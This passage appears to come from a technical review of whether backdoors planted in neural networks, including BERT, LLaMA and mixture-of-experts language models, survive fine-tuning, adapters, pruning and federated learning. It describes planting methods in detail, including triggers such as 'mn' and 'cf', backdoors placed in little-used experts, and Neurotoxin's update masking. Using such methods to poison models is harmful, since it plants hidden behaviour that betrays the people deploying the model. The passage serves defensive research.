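Li, Song and colleagues applied the classifier to the summary vector at each layer of a fine-tuned model to find out what fine-tuning had changed. In the early layers, the classifier still gave triggered sentences the attacker's label and clean sentences the correct one. The attack's success rate fell only in the top few layers.

They also compared the summary vectors for a sentence containing the trigger with those for the same sentence with the trigger replaced by an unseen string, "nm". In the early layers, the two vectors were nearly the same both in a model fine-tuned from clean BERT and in one poisoned with the gradient penalty. After layerwise poisoning, the vectors differed from the first layers onwards.

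This is fairly direct evidence that a backdoor can weaken while the layers that detect its trigger still respond to the trigger. The victim's data contained no triggers, but training on it still made the top layers less sensitive to the early layers' response. Li, Song and colleagues go further and conclude that fine-tuning changes only the top layers, but their probes measure the layers' output vectors, not their weights. The early weights could change substantially in directions that do not affect the response to "cf".

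### Frozen layers in image networks

For the transfer experiment in *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in a network that recognises US traffic signs, with a small sticker as the trigger. The victim then froze the convolutional layers, which extract features from the image, and retrained all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs.

The resulting network labelled 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, and 61.6% of signs with the trigger. For a network built in the same way from a US model without a backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger therefore lowered accuracy by 13.3 points in the network with the backdoor and by 2.5 points in the one without it. The backdoor survived, but it was much weaker than in the US network whose activity the researchers traced, where the trigger had caused errors on more than 98% of signs.

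The weights that detect the trigger had not changed. Certain neurons in the last convolutional layer had responded only to triggered signs in the US network, and they responded to triggered Swedish signs too. However, the victim had discarded the layers that turned this response into a wrong label. If such a neuron outputs zero on every clean sign, the new weights applied to its output get no gradient from clean data and stay at their random starting values, apart from any weight decay. The trigger then disturbs the new layers in a roughly arbitrary way, which would explain why it caused some errors but not many. When Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg multiplied these neurons' input weights by 100 before release, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 30.8%. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 59.4%, so these neurons must have responded to some clean signs.

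Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, designed a backdoor for which the victim's own data rebuild the missing link. Suppose the attacker wants a future face-recognition system to mistake anyone who wears the trigger for one particular person. The released network need not include that person among its labels. The attacker trains its lower layers so that a triggered image produces nearly the same internal vector as a photograph of the target. With $f$ as the network up to the chosen layer, $\varphi$ as a typical vector for the target and $D$ as a measure of distance, the training loss is

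$$\ell(x,y)+\lambda\,D\bigl(f(x^*),\varphi\bigr),$$

where the first term keeps the network accurate on ordinary images.

The victim freezes $f$ and trains the remaining layers, $h$, on clean photographs that include the target. Suppose that $h$ magnifies differences between its inputs by at most a factor $\Lambda$. For a triggered image $x^*$ and a real photograph $x_t$ of the target,

$$\|h(f(x^*))-h(f(x_t))\|\le\Lambda\,\|f(x^*)-f(x_t)\|.$$

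Training teaches $h$ to recognise $x_t$, and if the right-hand side is small, $x^*$ receives the same label. To ignore the trigger, the later layers would have to separate two almost identical vectors, and clean data don't train them to do so. Yao and colleagues prove a similar statement in words and claim that it holds however the victim updates the other layers. This claim is too strong, because a large $\Lambda$ could magnify the small difference that remains.

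The experiments tested the attack on handwritten digits, traffic signs, faces and irises. The number of layers the victim froze ranged from 3 of 4 for digits to 15 of 16 for irises. After clean training, the attack success rate was 96.6% on digits and 100% on the other three tasks. Clean accuracy was about the same as when training began from a network without the backdoor, except on faces, where it was 91.8% with the backdoored network and 97.4% without the backdoor.

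These results came partly from the trigger's pattern, which the attacker had optimised to resemble the target inside the network. With random patterns on traffic signs, the success rate was below 20%, although the victim froze the same layers.

In a further test, Yao and colleagues planted the face backdoor at layer 14 of 16 and varied how many layers the victim froze. They froze layers from the bottom up, so a victim who trained any layer before the 14th also trained the 14th, and the attack's success rate then dropped to 0%. Because the model, the task and the attack stayed the same, this is unusually clear evidence that freezing preserved the backdoor. It doesn't show that a backdoor in an early layer would survive if the victim trained that layer. Layer 14 is close to the output, and the researchers had much less success planting the backdoor in earlier layers. Training more layers on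 the same small dataset also reduced clean accuracy.

### Adapters on language models

Freezing most of a language model is now routine because adapters take less compute to train. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gan and colleagues, 2024) compared full fine-tuning with four methods that leave the released weights unchanged. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) learns small additions to weight matrices. Prompt-tuning learns a few artificial input vectors, and P-tuning v1 produces them with a small extra network. P-tuning v2 adds trained vectors at every layer, so it has more trainable parameters.

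The attacker planted each backdoor by training all the weights on IMDb reviews, and the victim then used clean SST-2 data. One trigger was the string "mn" and another the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". LLaMA here is the 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. All the backdoors had success rates above 95% before the victim's training. Afterwards the rates were:

| Model and trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt-tuning | P-tuning v1 | P-tuning v2 |
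|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, "mn" | 77.6% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| RoBERTa, "mn" | 13.8% | 99.7% | 100% | 99.96% | 43.8% |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.4% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 66.3% |
| LLaMA, "mn" | 33.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested |

If no clean sentence contains the token "mn", its embedding row receives no gradient under full fine-tuning and stays unchanged, as it does under LoRA. The large gaps between the two methods must then come from changes to the other weights. For RoBERTa and LLaMA, those changes removed most of the backdoor. This is strong evidence that an unchanged embedding row is often not enough to preserve a backdoor that the attacker spread over the whole network.

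The most informative frozen case is P-tuning v2, which left RoBERTa's released weights unchanged but reduced the success rate for "mn" to 43.8%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger number of trainable parameters. The added vectors changed the frozen layers' inputs and outputs enough to make the trigger fail more than half the time.

Adapters can preserve a backdoor even when the poisoned model has much left to learn about the victim's task. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) measured how well poisoned models handled the task before fine-tuning. A poisoned BERT that had never seen CR, a set of customer reviews, already labelled 86% of them correctly, so it needed only a small update. The poisoned LLaMA, though, scored 51% on SST-2, which is close to guessing. LoRA raised its accuracy to 96% and left the attack success rate at 100%.

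Full fine-tuning did not reliably remove the backdoors. It left 99.6% of the "mn" backdoor in LLaMA when the victim's data were customer reviews, and 98.6% in Vicuna, a model derived from LLaMA, on SST-2. On CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not, the "mn" and inserted-sentence triggers kept success rates of 98% to 100% in all three models in the table. The comparison between methods is also imperfectly controlled, because Zhao and colleagues used learning rates from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $2\times10^{-3}$ depending on the method. Still, in their SST-2 tests with an inserted word or sentence, LoRA always preserved at least as much of the backdoor as full fine-tuning.

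### When an adapter outweighs frozen weights

Luong and Chen asked how training added parameters could defeat a backdoor stored in frozen weights. Almost all their figures for full fine-tuning and LoRA match those of Zhao and colleagues to two decimal places, so they are not an independent replication. Their new evidence comes from their analysis and a modified adapter.

Take a linear classifier with frozen weights $W$ and an adapter that adds $s\,\Delta W$, where $s$ is a scaling factor. Let the vector $c$ pick out the correct label's score minus the score of the attacker's label. For a triggered input $x^*$, the lead of the correct label is

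$$c^{\top}(W+s\,\Delta W)\,x^*=-m_W+s\,m_\Delta,$$

where $m_W$ is the lead that the frozen weights give the attacker's label and $m_\Delta$ is the adapter's contribution in the other direction. The backdoor fails once $s\,m_\Delta$ exceeds $m_W$. The adapter doesn't need to erase anything in $W$, or to have seen the trigger, as long as what it learned from clean text still favours the correct label when the trigger is present.

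To turn this into a condition on the weights, write $\sigma(\cdot)$ for a matrix's largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch a vector. For inputs of length 1, $m_W$ is at most $\|c\|\,\sigma(W)$. If $m_\Delta$ is at least $\rho\,\|c\|\,\sigma(\Delta W)$ for some positive $\rho$, the backdoor is certain to fail when

$$s>\frac{\sigma(W)}{\rho\,\sigma(\Delta W)}.$$

Luong and Chen state a lower threshold, which also includes a factor for the backdoor's strength. But a guarantee would need a maximum for that strength, and they assume only a minimum. The threshold above avoids this problem by using the largest possible value of $m_W$.

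In every BERT and RoBERTa layer examined, the largest singular value of the LoRA update was far below that of the frozen weights. When a LoRA update trained on LLaMA was multiplied by increasing factors, the attack success rate stayed near its maximum at first and then fell sharply, as the inequality suggests. Scaling a matrix does not change its rank, so the update's low rank cannot have preserved the backdoor in this experiment. Very large factors, such as 128, also reduced clean accuracy.

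The modified method, RoRA, removes the backdoor with fewer drawbacks. During training, it randomly switches off 10% of the frozen weights' contribution, so the adapter has to learn more of the clean task itself. After training, it scales up each update until its largest singular value equals that of the frozen matrix. A further penalty is meant to keep the update away from the frozen matrix's main directions. As printed, though, the penalty uses all the singular vectors, which makes it the same as ordinary weight decay on the adapter when the matrix is square. It could have the intended effect only if the researchers used just the leading vectors.

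On SST-2 with the trigger "mn", RoRA left attack success rates of 7.5% in BERT, 6.5% in RoBERTa and 2.3% in LLaMA, with clean accuracy between 92% and 96%. The released weights remained unchanged underneath the adapter. When RoRA switched off 5% of the frozen weights' contribution in LLaMA instead of 10%, the attack success rate was 54%.

RoRA was less effective on CoLA. In BERT, it reduced the success rate of the trigger "mn" to 4.9%, but the inserted sentence still succeeded 60% of the time, and 75% in RoBERTa. Some of these successes may not be due to the backdoor. The attacker's target was label 0, which means unacceptable in CoLA, and inserting a whole sentence into another can make it ungrammatical. Neither team reports how often a clean model gives that label to the same altered sentences.

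## Experiments with seldom-active units and experts

A dormant unit's weights can stay the same even when the victim trains the whole network. Defenders of image networks hoped to use this dormancy to remove backdoors. If a backdoor sits in units that clean images don't use, a defender can delete those units with little loss of accuracy on clean images.

### Deleting the units that clean inputs leave off

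Liu and colleagues developed fine-pruning on three backdoored networks. The first recognised faces and labelled anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. The second recognised spoken digits and output the next digit up when the recording contained a certain noise pattern. The third classified traffic signs and misclassified those with a Post-it note on them.

To measure dormancy, the defender runs the network on $n$ clean inputs and records the average activation of each unit $j$:

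$$\bar a_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_j(x_i).$$

The networks use ReLU units, so an average activation of exactly zero means the unit was off on every input tested. The defender deletes units one at a time, starting with the lowest average, and stops when clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, where deleting a unit means deleting a whole filter.

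The first units removed respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changes nothing. The next units respond only to the trigger, and removing them lowers the attack success rate. Removing more units after that starts to reduce clean accuracy. In the three networks, the attack success rate dropped sharply once 68% to 82% of the layer's units were gone, while clean accuracy was still close to its original level. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't observe the attack success rate, and has to use clean accuracy to decide when to stop. Stopping after a 4% loss of accuracy reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

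### An attacker who expects pruning

Liu and colleagues then designed a pruning-aware attack that keeps the backdoor out of the dormant units. The attacker removes those units before training the backdoor into the network, so the backdoor has to share units with the clean task. The attacker then restores the removed units, with their biases lowered to keep them inactive. A defender who prunes by average activation deletes these decoys first.

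In the resulting face network, about 84% of the units in the last convolutional layer were dormant on both clean and triggered images, and the rest handled both. Pruning alone no longer worked, because clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time the face backdoor weakened. For speech, reducing the backdoor's success rate to the earlier 13% lowered accuracy by 55% instead of 4%.

Fine-pruning adds clean fine-tuning after the deletions. These are the attack success rates for both kinds of attack:

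| Network and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Against the ordinary attacks on speech and traffic signs, fine-pruning did better than pruning or fine-tuning alone. Pruning removes units that clean gradients can't update, and fine-tuning repairs the lost accuracy while changing the units that remain. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points after fine-pruning, and for traffic signs it rose. The traffic-sign figures overstate how much of the backdoor remains. The attacker wanted any wrong answer there, so ordinary mistakes on signs with a note count as successes.

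Liu and colleagues say fine-tuning alone is weak because dormant units receive no gradient. The ordinary traffic-sign backdoor fits this explanation well, since fine-tuning lowered its success rate by only 7 points. The face backdoor doesn't fit, because fine-tuning alone removed it completely even though its units were clearly dormant on clean faces in the activation plots. The weights of those units may well have stayed the same, but fine-tuning could also change the two convolutional layers below them, which determine whether the sunglasses activate those units, and the fully connected layers above them.

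The explanation also implies that fine-tuning should weaken the pruning-aware backdoors more than the ordinary ones, because they use units that clean inputs activate. Only the traffic-sign network showed this pattern, with the success rate falling by 48 points for the pruning-aware backdoor and 7 for the ordinary one. In the speech network, the ordinary backdoor's success rate fell more, by 33.5 points compared with 26. The face network can't show a difference because both backdoors disappeared.

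Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker who expects fine-tuning without pruning should use the ordinary attack, but in the speech network the pruning-aware attack kept the higher success rate. It's not obvious why fine-pruning reduced that attack's success rate from 52% to 0%. If pruning had removed only decoys, the later fine-tuning should have worked about as well as fine-tuning alone. Presumably the defender also pruned some of the shared units.

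The researchers offer no guarantee against a better attack. They describe fine-tuning as continued training from a starting point the attacker chose, so a backdoor survives if the attacker can find a nearby minimum of the clean loss that still contains it. They suggest adding noise to the weights before fine-tuning, because enough noise would make fine-tuning equivalent to training from scratch, but they did not test how much is needed.

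### The same trigger in units that clean inputs use

A backdoored network can also lack dormant backdoor units even when the attacker did nothing to avoid them. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, retrained the network with the sunglasses backdoor, varying the learning rate, batch size, starting weights, image preprocessing and optimiser. This produced a network in which the units that responded to the sunglasses also responded to clean faces. Fine-pruning had removed the backdoor from the 2018 network, but in this one it only reduced the attack's success rate from 99.98% to 95.97%. Whether a backdoor relies on dormant units can therefore depend on training choices that have nothing to do with the trigger.

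They also tested fine-pruning on eight other backdoored networks. The success rates were:

| Data and trigger | Before | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, a pattern that shifts each digit to the next | 95.9% | 57.4% |
| Handwritten digits, fixed noise on correctly labelled training images | 100% | 14.7% |
| Small photographs, a yellow triangle and a red square together | 99.9% | 99.6% |
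| Traffic signs, a Post-it note | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Traffic signs, a photo filter | 90.1% | 45.5% |
| Faces, sunglasses | 99.98% | 95.97% |
| Faces, lipstick | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| Faces, lipstick / coloured eyebrows / sunglasses, one target person | 92.2% / 92.2% / 100% | 45.0% / 64.7% / 94.9% |
| Faces, lipstick / coloured eyebrows / sunglasses, three target people | 91.5% / 91.4% / 100% | 52.4% / 82.3% / 0% |

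The last network is the most useful one here because its three backdoors all went through the same pruning and clean fine-tuning. The sunglasses backdoor vanished, while the eyebrow backdoor kept a success rate of 82.3%. Since the clean data were identical, the difference must come from how the network stored each backdoor or how strong each one was. The sunglasses trigger survived almost intact in the other two networks in the table that used it, so the trigger itself does not explain the difference.

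Veldanda and Garg show unit activations for just one network, whose only trigger is the sunglasses, so the other backdoors may have survived for different reasons. They also don't identify which hyperparameter mattered.

The sunglasses network is still a difficult case for the missing-gradient explanation. Liu and colleagues expected fine-tuning to remove a backdoor if clean inputs activated its units, because those units would then receive updates. Clean faces did activate the units in this network, but the backdoor survived fine-tuning. There are two possible reasons that do not depend on the units being dormant. Clean accuracy was already 97.9%, so the errors, and therefore the gradients in every layer, may have been small. Alternatively, the updates may have been substantial but not opposed the backdoor.

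### Planting a backdoor in little-used experts

A mixture-of-experts layer seems to offer an attacker something better than a dormant unit, since an unselected expert's gradient is exactly zero whatever its activation function. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *BADMOE*, built an attack on language models around little-used experts. They measured an expert's usage as the share of the $T$ tokens in a sample of clean text for which the router selected it. With $S(x_t)$ as the set of experts selected for token $x_t$,

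$$r_i=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\,[\,i\in S(x_t)\,].$$

If the router picks $K$ of $N$ experts for each token, the average usage is $K/N$, which is 0.25 for Mixtral (two of eight experts) and 0.125 for OLMoE (eight of 64).

The attacker looks for two experts in one layer that the target task rarely uses, and for a short trigger that the router already sends to them. Using data that is 1% poisoned, the attacker then trains those experts, along with adapters on the attention modules, to produce its chosen output when the trigger appears. The router stays fixed throughout, and the model runs without special handling.

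Low usage mainly serves to protect clean behaviour. Suppose the attacker changes the output of infected expert $i$ by $\Delta_i$, and no such change is larger than $\Gamma$. With $g_i$ as the weight that the router gives the expert, the direct effect on the layer's output is at most

$$\Bigl\|\sum_{i}g_i\,\Delta_i\Bigr\|\le\Gamma\sum_{i}g_i,$$

where the sums run over the infected experts that the router selected for the token. If clean tokens seldom reach those experts, the right-hand side is usually zero and the model behaves as before. The same weight $g_i$ multiplies the clean gradient of the expert, so a backdoor that clean text hardly notices should also be one that clean text hardly updates. The bound leaves out the attention adapters, which process every token.

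The attack worked on nearly all the combinations of task and model tested, with success rates mostly above 98%. Wang and colleagues then confirmed that the backdoor depends on the chosen experts. When they replaced the two infected experts with clean versions, successes among 200 triggered prompts fell from 196–199 to zero in all three models. Replacing two other experts changed nothing. Forcing clean prompts through the infected experts produced no malicious answers, so the experts are necessary for the backdoor, but routing alone doesn't activate it. Few experiments on persistence locate a backdoor this clearly.

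### Persistence under clean fine-tuning

Wang and colleagues did test whether the backdoor survives clean fine-tuning, but only in Mixtral and on one task, in which the trigger makes the model insult the user. They compared it with four other attacks:

| Attack | Before | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase "Bad Magic" | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| The word "OpenAI" | 96.5% | 76.0% |
| The phrase "Current year" | 99.0% | 86.5% |
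| Direct editing of all experts in one layer | 57.5% | 0.5% |
| Little-used experts with an optimised trigger (BadMoE) | 100% | 98.5% |

BadMoE's success rate was still 92.5% after a longer test of three epochs on 4,000 clean instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that clean text uses the infected experts less, so they receive fewer relevant updates, which may help preserve the backdoor. Three details in their results make this explanation doubtful.

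According to the paper, the three fixed-word attacks trained the same experts as BadMoE and were meant to differ only in the trigger. They lost between 7.5 and 20.5 points, while BadMoE lost 1.5. Low usage can't explain this difference, since the attacks share the same experts. The difference must come from the trigger, perhaps because BadMoE's optimised trigger reaches the infected experts more reliably.

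The infected experts in Mixtral were also used regularly. On clean prompts, the backdoored model routed 19.6% of tokens to one and 22.4% to the other, compared with an average of 25% per expert. Together they received 24.3% of the router's total probability, close to the 25% that two of eight experts would get from an even split. Fine-tuning on a victim's clean data would therefore give both experts plenty of gradient. Usage was far lower in OLMoE, at 1.9% and 0.3%, so that model would have been a much better place to test persistence.

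The victim in these tests trained with low-rank adaptation. If a new adapter was added on top of the released model, the infected experts' own weights were frozen, however many clean tokens those experts processed. The backdoor's high persistence may then have the same cause as in the adapter experiments on BERT and LLaMA. Wang and colleagues state that they did not test full fine-tuning.

Backdoors made by direct weight editing seemed to persist in Cui and colleagues' tests, but at success rates that may have been no better than chance. In this test, the baseline is close to zero because a clean model doesn't insult its users, and the edited backdoor disappeared almost entirely. The models and the edits differ, but this result adds to the suspicion that the earlier persistence was not real.

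No experiment in the paper compares how long backdoors persist in rarely used and heavily used experts. Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in experts with low, median and high usage, and in randomly chosen ones, but measured success only before any clean fine-tuning. On the insult task, the success rates for low, median and high usage were 98%, 96% and 85% in Mixtral, and 99.5%, 75% and 95% in OLMoE. On a news-classification task, even the most used experts gave success rates of 97% or more. Low usage may make a backdoor somewhat easier to plant, though success did not fall steadily with usage in OLMoE.

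### Rare on one task, common on another

Usage is a property of an expert and a body of text together. Wang and colleagues made this point with a control experiment on OLMoE. They chose two experts that the instruction-following data of the target task seldom used, but that a different task, summarising chat conversations, used more than any others in the layer:

| Infected expert | Usage on the target task | Usage on chat summaries |
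|---|---|---|
| Expert 27 | 0.04 (55th of 64) | 0.72 (1st) |
| Expert 10 | 0.10 (35th of 64) | 0.55 (2nd) |

The attack still worked on 499 of 500 triggered prompts. The chat summaries were no worse, scoring 35.07 for word overlap with reference summaries, compared with 34.89 for a model given the same training without poisoned examples.

The attack therefore doesn't need experts that are idle everywhere, and arguably doesn't need idle experts at all. More than half the tokens in a conversation passed through each infected expert without any visible effect on the summaries. An expert is a small network with many weights, and it can evidently learn to respond to the vectors that the trigger produces while processing vectors from ordinary conversations much as before. Clean and backdoor behaviour are then separated inside the expert, which the usage figures don't measure.

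For persistence, what matters is how often the expert is used on the victim's training data, which the attacker usually doesn't know. Fine-tuning this model on more instructions would update expert 27 with about 4% of the tokens, while fine-tuning it on chat summaries would update the same expert with 72% of them. The control is close to an ideal test of the missing-gradient explanation, since an experimenter could fine-tune all of this model's weights on each dataset separately and compare what is left of the backdoor. The two datasets would also differ in other ways, such as how well the model already fits them, so the comparison would need a second backdoor in experts with the opposite pattern of use. Wang and colleagues did not fine-tune the model on either dataset after planting the backdoor.

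The same distinction limits what a defender can achieve by deleting rarely used experts. When Wang and colleagues removed every expert with below-average usage, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% in Mixtral and OLMoE. But in OLMoE the score for chat summaries fell from 31.6 to 5.9, and the rated quality of ordinary answers fell from 5.4 to 2.9 out of 10. Average usage is a very high threshold for calling an expert redundant, and an expert rarely used in one task may be essential to another. A gentler defence kept all the experts but redirected tokens away from the least used ones, two per layer in Mixtral and eight in OLMoE. The attack success rate was then 18% in Mixtral and 0.5% in OLMoE, and other performance fell less than when experts were deleted.

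### Backdoors in experts that clean inputs use heavily

Two other attacks from 2025 put the backdoor in experts chosen for reasons other than low usage. In *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the attacker picks the experts whose gradients differ most between clean and triggered text, and restricts triggered inputs to them. Retraining part of a small mixture-of-experts model on clean data lowered the attack's success rate by 7 to 16 percentage points, depending on the task. On film reviews, it fell from 90.4% to 74.6%. The paper doesn't report how often clean text used the chosen experts. Clean training also cannot remove the restriction on triggered inputs, which is a rule in the attack's procedure, so the backdoor's survival is hard to attribute to the weights alone.

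te Lintelo, Chan and Picek (2025), in *BadPatches*, studied image models in which the router works on small patches of the picture and ignores many of them. Their attack places the trigger in patches that show the main object, because the router nearly always processes those. The backdoor therefore ends up in experts that clean images use all the time.

They tried fine-pruning on V-MoE, a model with 14.7 billion parameters, and deleted the least active units inside its experts. Before the defence, the attack success rate was 93.3%. The results at three levels of pruning were:

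| Units deleted | Success after pruning | Success after fine-tuning | Clean accuracy: start → pruning → fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.8% | 35.2% | 91.7% → 88.1% → 91.1% |
| 20% | 92.4% | 33.6% | 91.7% → 82.5% → 90.5% |
| 30% | 91.5% | 31.4% | 91.7% → 73.8% → 90.1% |

Pruning barely weakened the backdoor. Deleting 30% of the units lowered clean accuracy by 18 points, whereas Liu and colleagues could delete more than two thirds of a layer with little loss of accuracy, so the least active units in these experts were not dormant in the same sense. Five epochs of clean fine-tuning then removed most of the backdoor, about equally well however many units had been pruned. te Lintelo and colleagues conclude that the backdoor had become entangled with ordinary features in the experts used by images both with and without the trigger.

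This result fits the missing-gradient explanation for a backdoor in frequently used parameters, since clean images constantly reach those experts and clean training lowered the attack success rate by about 60 percentage points. But it is only half of a test, because no one planted a comparable backdoor in the model's idle experts. The experiment also didn't include fine-tuning without pruning, although the small differences between pruning levels suggest the result would have been similar.

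The defence may also have weakened the backdoor by changing the router instead of the experts. For one image with an ordinary square trigger, te Lintelo and colleagues found that the model processed the patch containing the trigger less often after the defence than before. If this happens generally, clean fine-tuning can disable a backdoor in an expert without changing the expert, because the router stops sending the trigger to it. This could happen even to an idle expert, since the router learns from every clean input.

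## Experiments in federated learning

Federated learning allows a more direct test of the missing-gradient explanation, because the attacker can see where honest training changes the model. The server sends out a new shared model in every round, and the difference between two consecutive models is the combined update from the clients. An attacker who controls one client can use this difference to work out which weights the honest clients are changing most, and avoid storing the backdoor in those weights. After the attacker leaves, researchers can measure the attack success rate in every later round, instead of only once after fine-tuning.

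### Avoiding the largest updates

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, started from the observation that a few coordinates (individual weights) account for most of the length of an averaged update. Let $S$ be the $k\%$ of coordinates that changed most in the previous round. The attacker computes the gradient $g_b$ of the backdoor loss as usual, but applies it only outside $S$:

$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i-\eta\,g_{b,i}\quad\text{for } i\notin S.$$

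If the top 5% of coordinates hold 90% of an update's squared length, the rest of the update has $\sqrt{0.1}$, or about 32%, of the full length. The largest possible overlap between a similar honest update and the attacker's changes therefore falls by about two thirds.

This restriction is mild. With $k=5$, the attacker can still use 95% of the network, including many weights that honest clients change regularly. The backdoor may also depend on the weights in $S$, which honest clients keep changing.

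The experiments covered ten combinations of task and model. The tasks included next-word prediction on Reddit posts, sentiment classification, and recognition of small photographs and handwritten characters. Ten devices out of 1,000 to 8,000 took part in each round, and the attacker controlled one of them for a limited number of rounds. The server clipped every update to a maximum length.

Zhang, Panda and colleagues measured durability as a backdoor's lifespan,

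$$l=\max\{t:\alpha(\theta_t,\hat D)>\kappa\},$$

where $t$ counts rounds since the attacker left, $\alpha$ is the attack success rate on the poisoned data $\hat D$, and $\kappa$ is usually 50%. The formula gives the last round above the threshold, whereas their text describes the first round below it. The two can differ considerably if the success rate fluctuates.

These are the lifespans on Reddit with an LSTM, an older type of language model, for ordinary poisoning and then for Neurotoxin with $k=5$:

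| Rounds with the attacker present | Trigger set 1 | Trigger set 2 | Trigger set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 11 → 67 | 17 → 70 | 18 → 54 |
| 80 | 44 → 197 | 78 → 123 | 124 → 235 |
| 100 | 55 → 235 | 108 → 173 | 159 → 173 |

Neurotoxin backdoors outlasted ordinary ones in every case, but their advantage shrank the more rounds the attacker took part in. They lasted three to six times as long after 40 rounds of attack, and 1.1 to 4.3 times as long after 100. Longer training presumably strengthens the ordinary backdoor, so an attacker can gain some of the same durability without choosing which coordinates to update.

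The first two trigger sets consist of words that are common in the Reddit data, so honest clients train on the trigger words with ordinary continuations. This is a harsher test of the backdoor than training on data without the triggers. When the trigger was a single common word, Neurotoxin extended the backdoor's lifespan from 32 rounds to 122.

Results on the other tasks varied. In one CIFAR-10 test, where the attacker mislabelled images of one class, Neurotoxin extended the backdoor's lifespan from 116 rounds to 279. But it gave little improvement on film reviews or GPT-2, because ordinary backdoors were already easy to plant in those tests. GPT-2, a 120-million-parameter transformer, is the closest of these models to current language models.

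### Tightening the restriction

If persistence depended only on how little honest clients change the chosen weights, excluding more of the busy weights should make the backdoor last longer. This is what happened on Reddit after 80 rounds of attack:

| Coordinates excluded | Trigger set 1 | Trigger set 2 | Trigger set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 78 | 124 |
| 1% | 131 | 120 | 302 |
| 5% | 197 | 123 | 235 |
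| 15% | 132 | 22 | 51 |
| 25% | 49 | 4 | 24 |
| 45% | 6 | 1 | 16 |

Backdoors had a much shorter lifespan when the attacker excluded 45% of the coordinates than when it excluded none. Zhang, Panda and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the backdoor under the constraint. The comparison fixed the number of attack rounds but not the strength of the backdoor, so the tightly restricted backdoors were probably weaker when the attacker left. The table therefore can't show whether they would decay more slowly than unrestricted backdoors of the same starting strength.

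The mask also flattened the backdoor loss. On CIFAR-10, its largest curvature was 899 after ordinary poisoning and 210 after Neurotoxin. A flatter loss rises less when weights change, whichever weights they are. Some of the backdoor's extra lifespan may therefore come from flatness rather than from the use of weights that honest clients rarely update.

### Predicting the next update from the last one

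The attacker wants to avoid the weights that honest clients will change after it stops participating, but it can only observe past updates. It can use the last round's updates to predict which weights those will be, which works if honest clients keep changing the same ones. The prediction becomes less reliable if the next ten devices hold different data or if the honest task later changes.

Repeated attacks create another problem. If the attacker took part in the previous round, the combined update includes its own contribution, so the mask may exclude weights where the attacker has just begun to store the backdoor. The attacker also recomputes the mask each time, so it may change weights in one round that it avoided in the last. Over 80 rounds, the backdoor could spread across much of the network.

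Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *BackFed*, a later benchmark, that Neurotoxin's effectiveness depended on whether the malicious clients shared a dataset. When each client had its own data, their masks differed, and together their updates covered more of the weights that honest clients use. Attackers who download the same combined update should get the same mask, so these clients presumably estimated their masks from their own data or took part in different rounds.

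Dao and colleagues also report that the original study trained and tested the backdoor on the same data, which could make it look stronger than it would be on new inputs. They found that a low server learning rate, which makes the shared model change less in each round, makes backdoors last longer. Backdoor lifespans from experiments with different server settings are therefore not directly comparable.

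### Rows that honest clients do not use

Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, adapted the single-row attack of Yang and colleagues. The malicious client first trains normally on the clean task, then optimises only the embedding rows of rare triggers such as "cf". The main tests use DistilBERT as a classifier, so training on honest data that lacks the trigger does not update the trigger's row.

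Averaging still weakens the attack at first. If the attacker changes a row by $d$ and the other nine clients leave it alone, the average update is $d/10$. But the server in these tests used momentum of 0.9 and a learning rate of 1. With the standard momentum rule, later rounds repeat the push at 90% of its previous size each time, so the total movement is

$$\frac{d}{10}\left(1+0.9+0.9^2+\cdots\right)=d.$$

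The row can therefore keep moving towards the attacker's value after the attacker stops taking part. This follows from the server's settings, and Yoo and Kwak did not measure it.

They also found that the backdoor lost accuracy between attacks, although honest clients did not train the trigger rows. They expected this, since the other parameters "may substantially change". Their remedy, gradient ensembling, optimises the row against several recent versions of the model so that it works with a wider range of surrounding weights. These are the backdoor accuracies in the final round, where a smaller $\alpha$ means that clients' data differ more:

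| Task | One model version | Several model versions |
|---|---|---|
| News topics, $\alpha=1$ | 91.3% | 98.4% |
| News topics, $\alpha=5$ | 89.6% | 92.4% |
| News topics, $\alpha=10$ | 77.2% | 86.9% |
| Film reviews, $\alpha=5$ | 92.8% | 98.2% |
| Film reviews, $\alpha=10$ | 98.2% | 99.1% |

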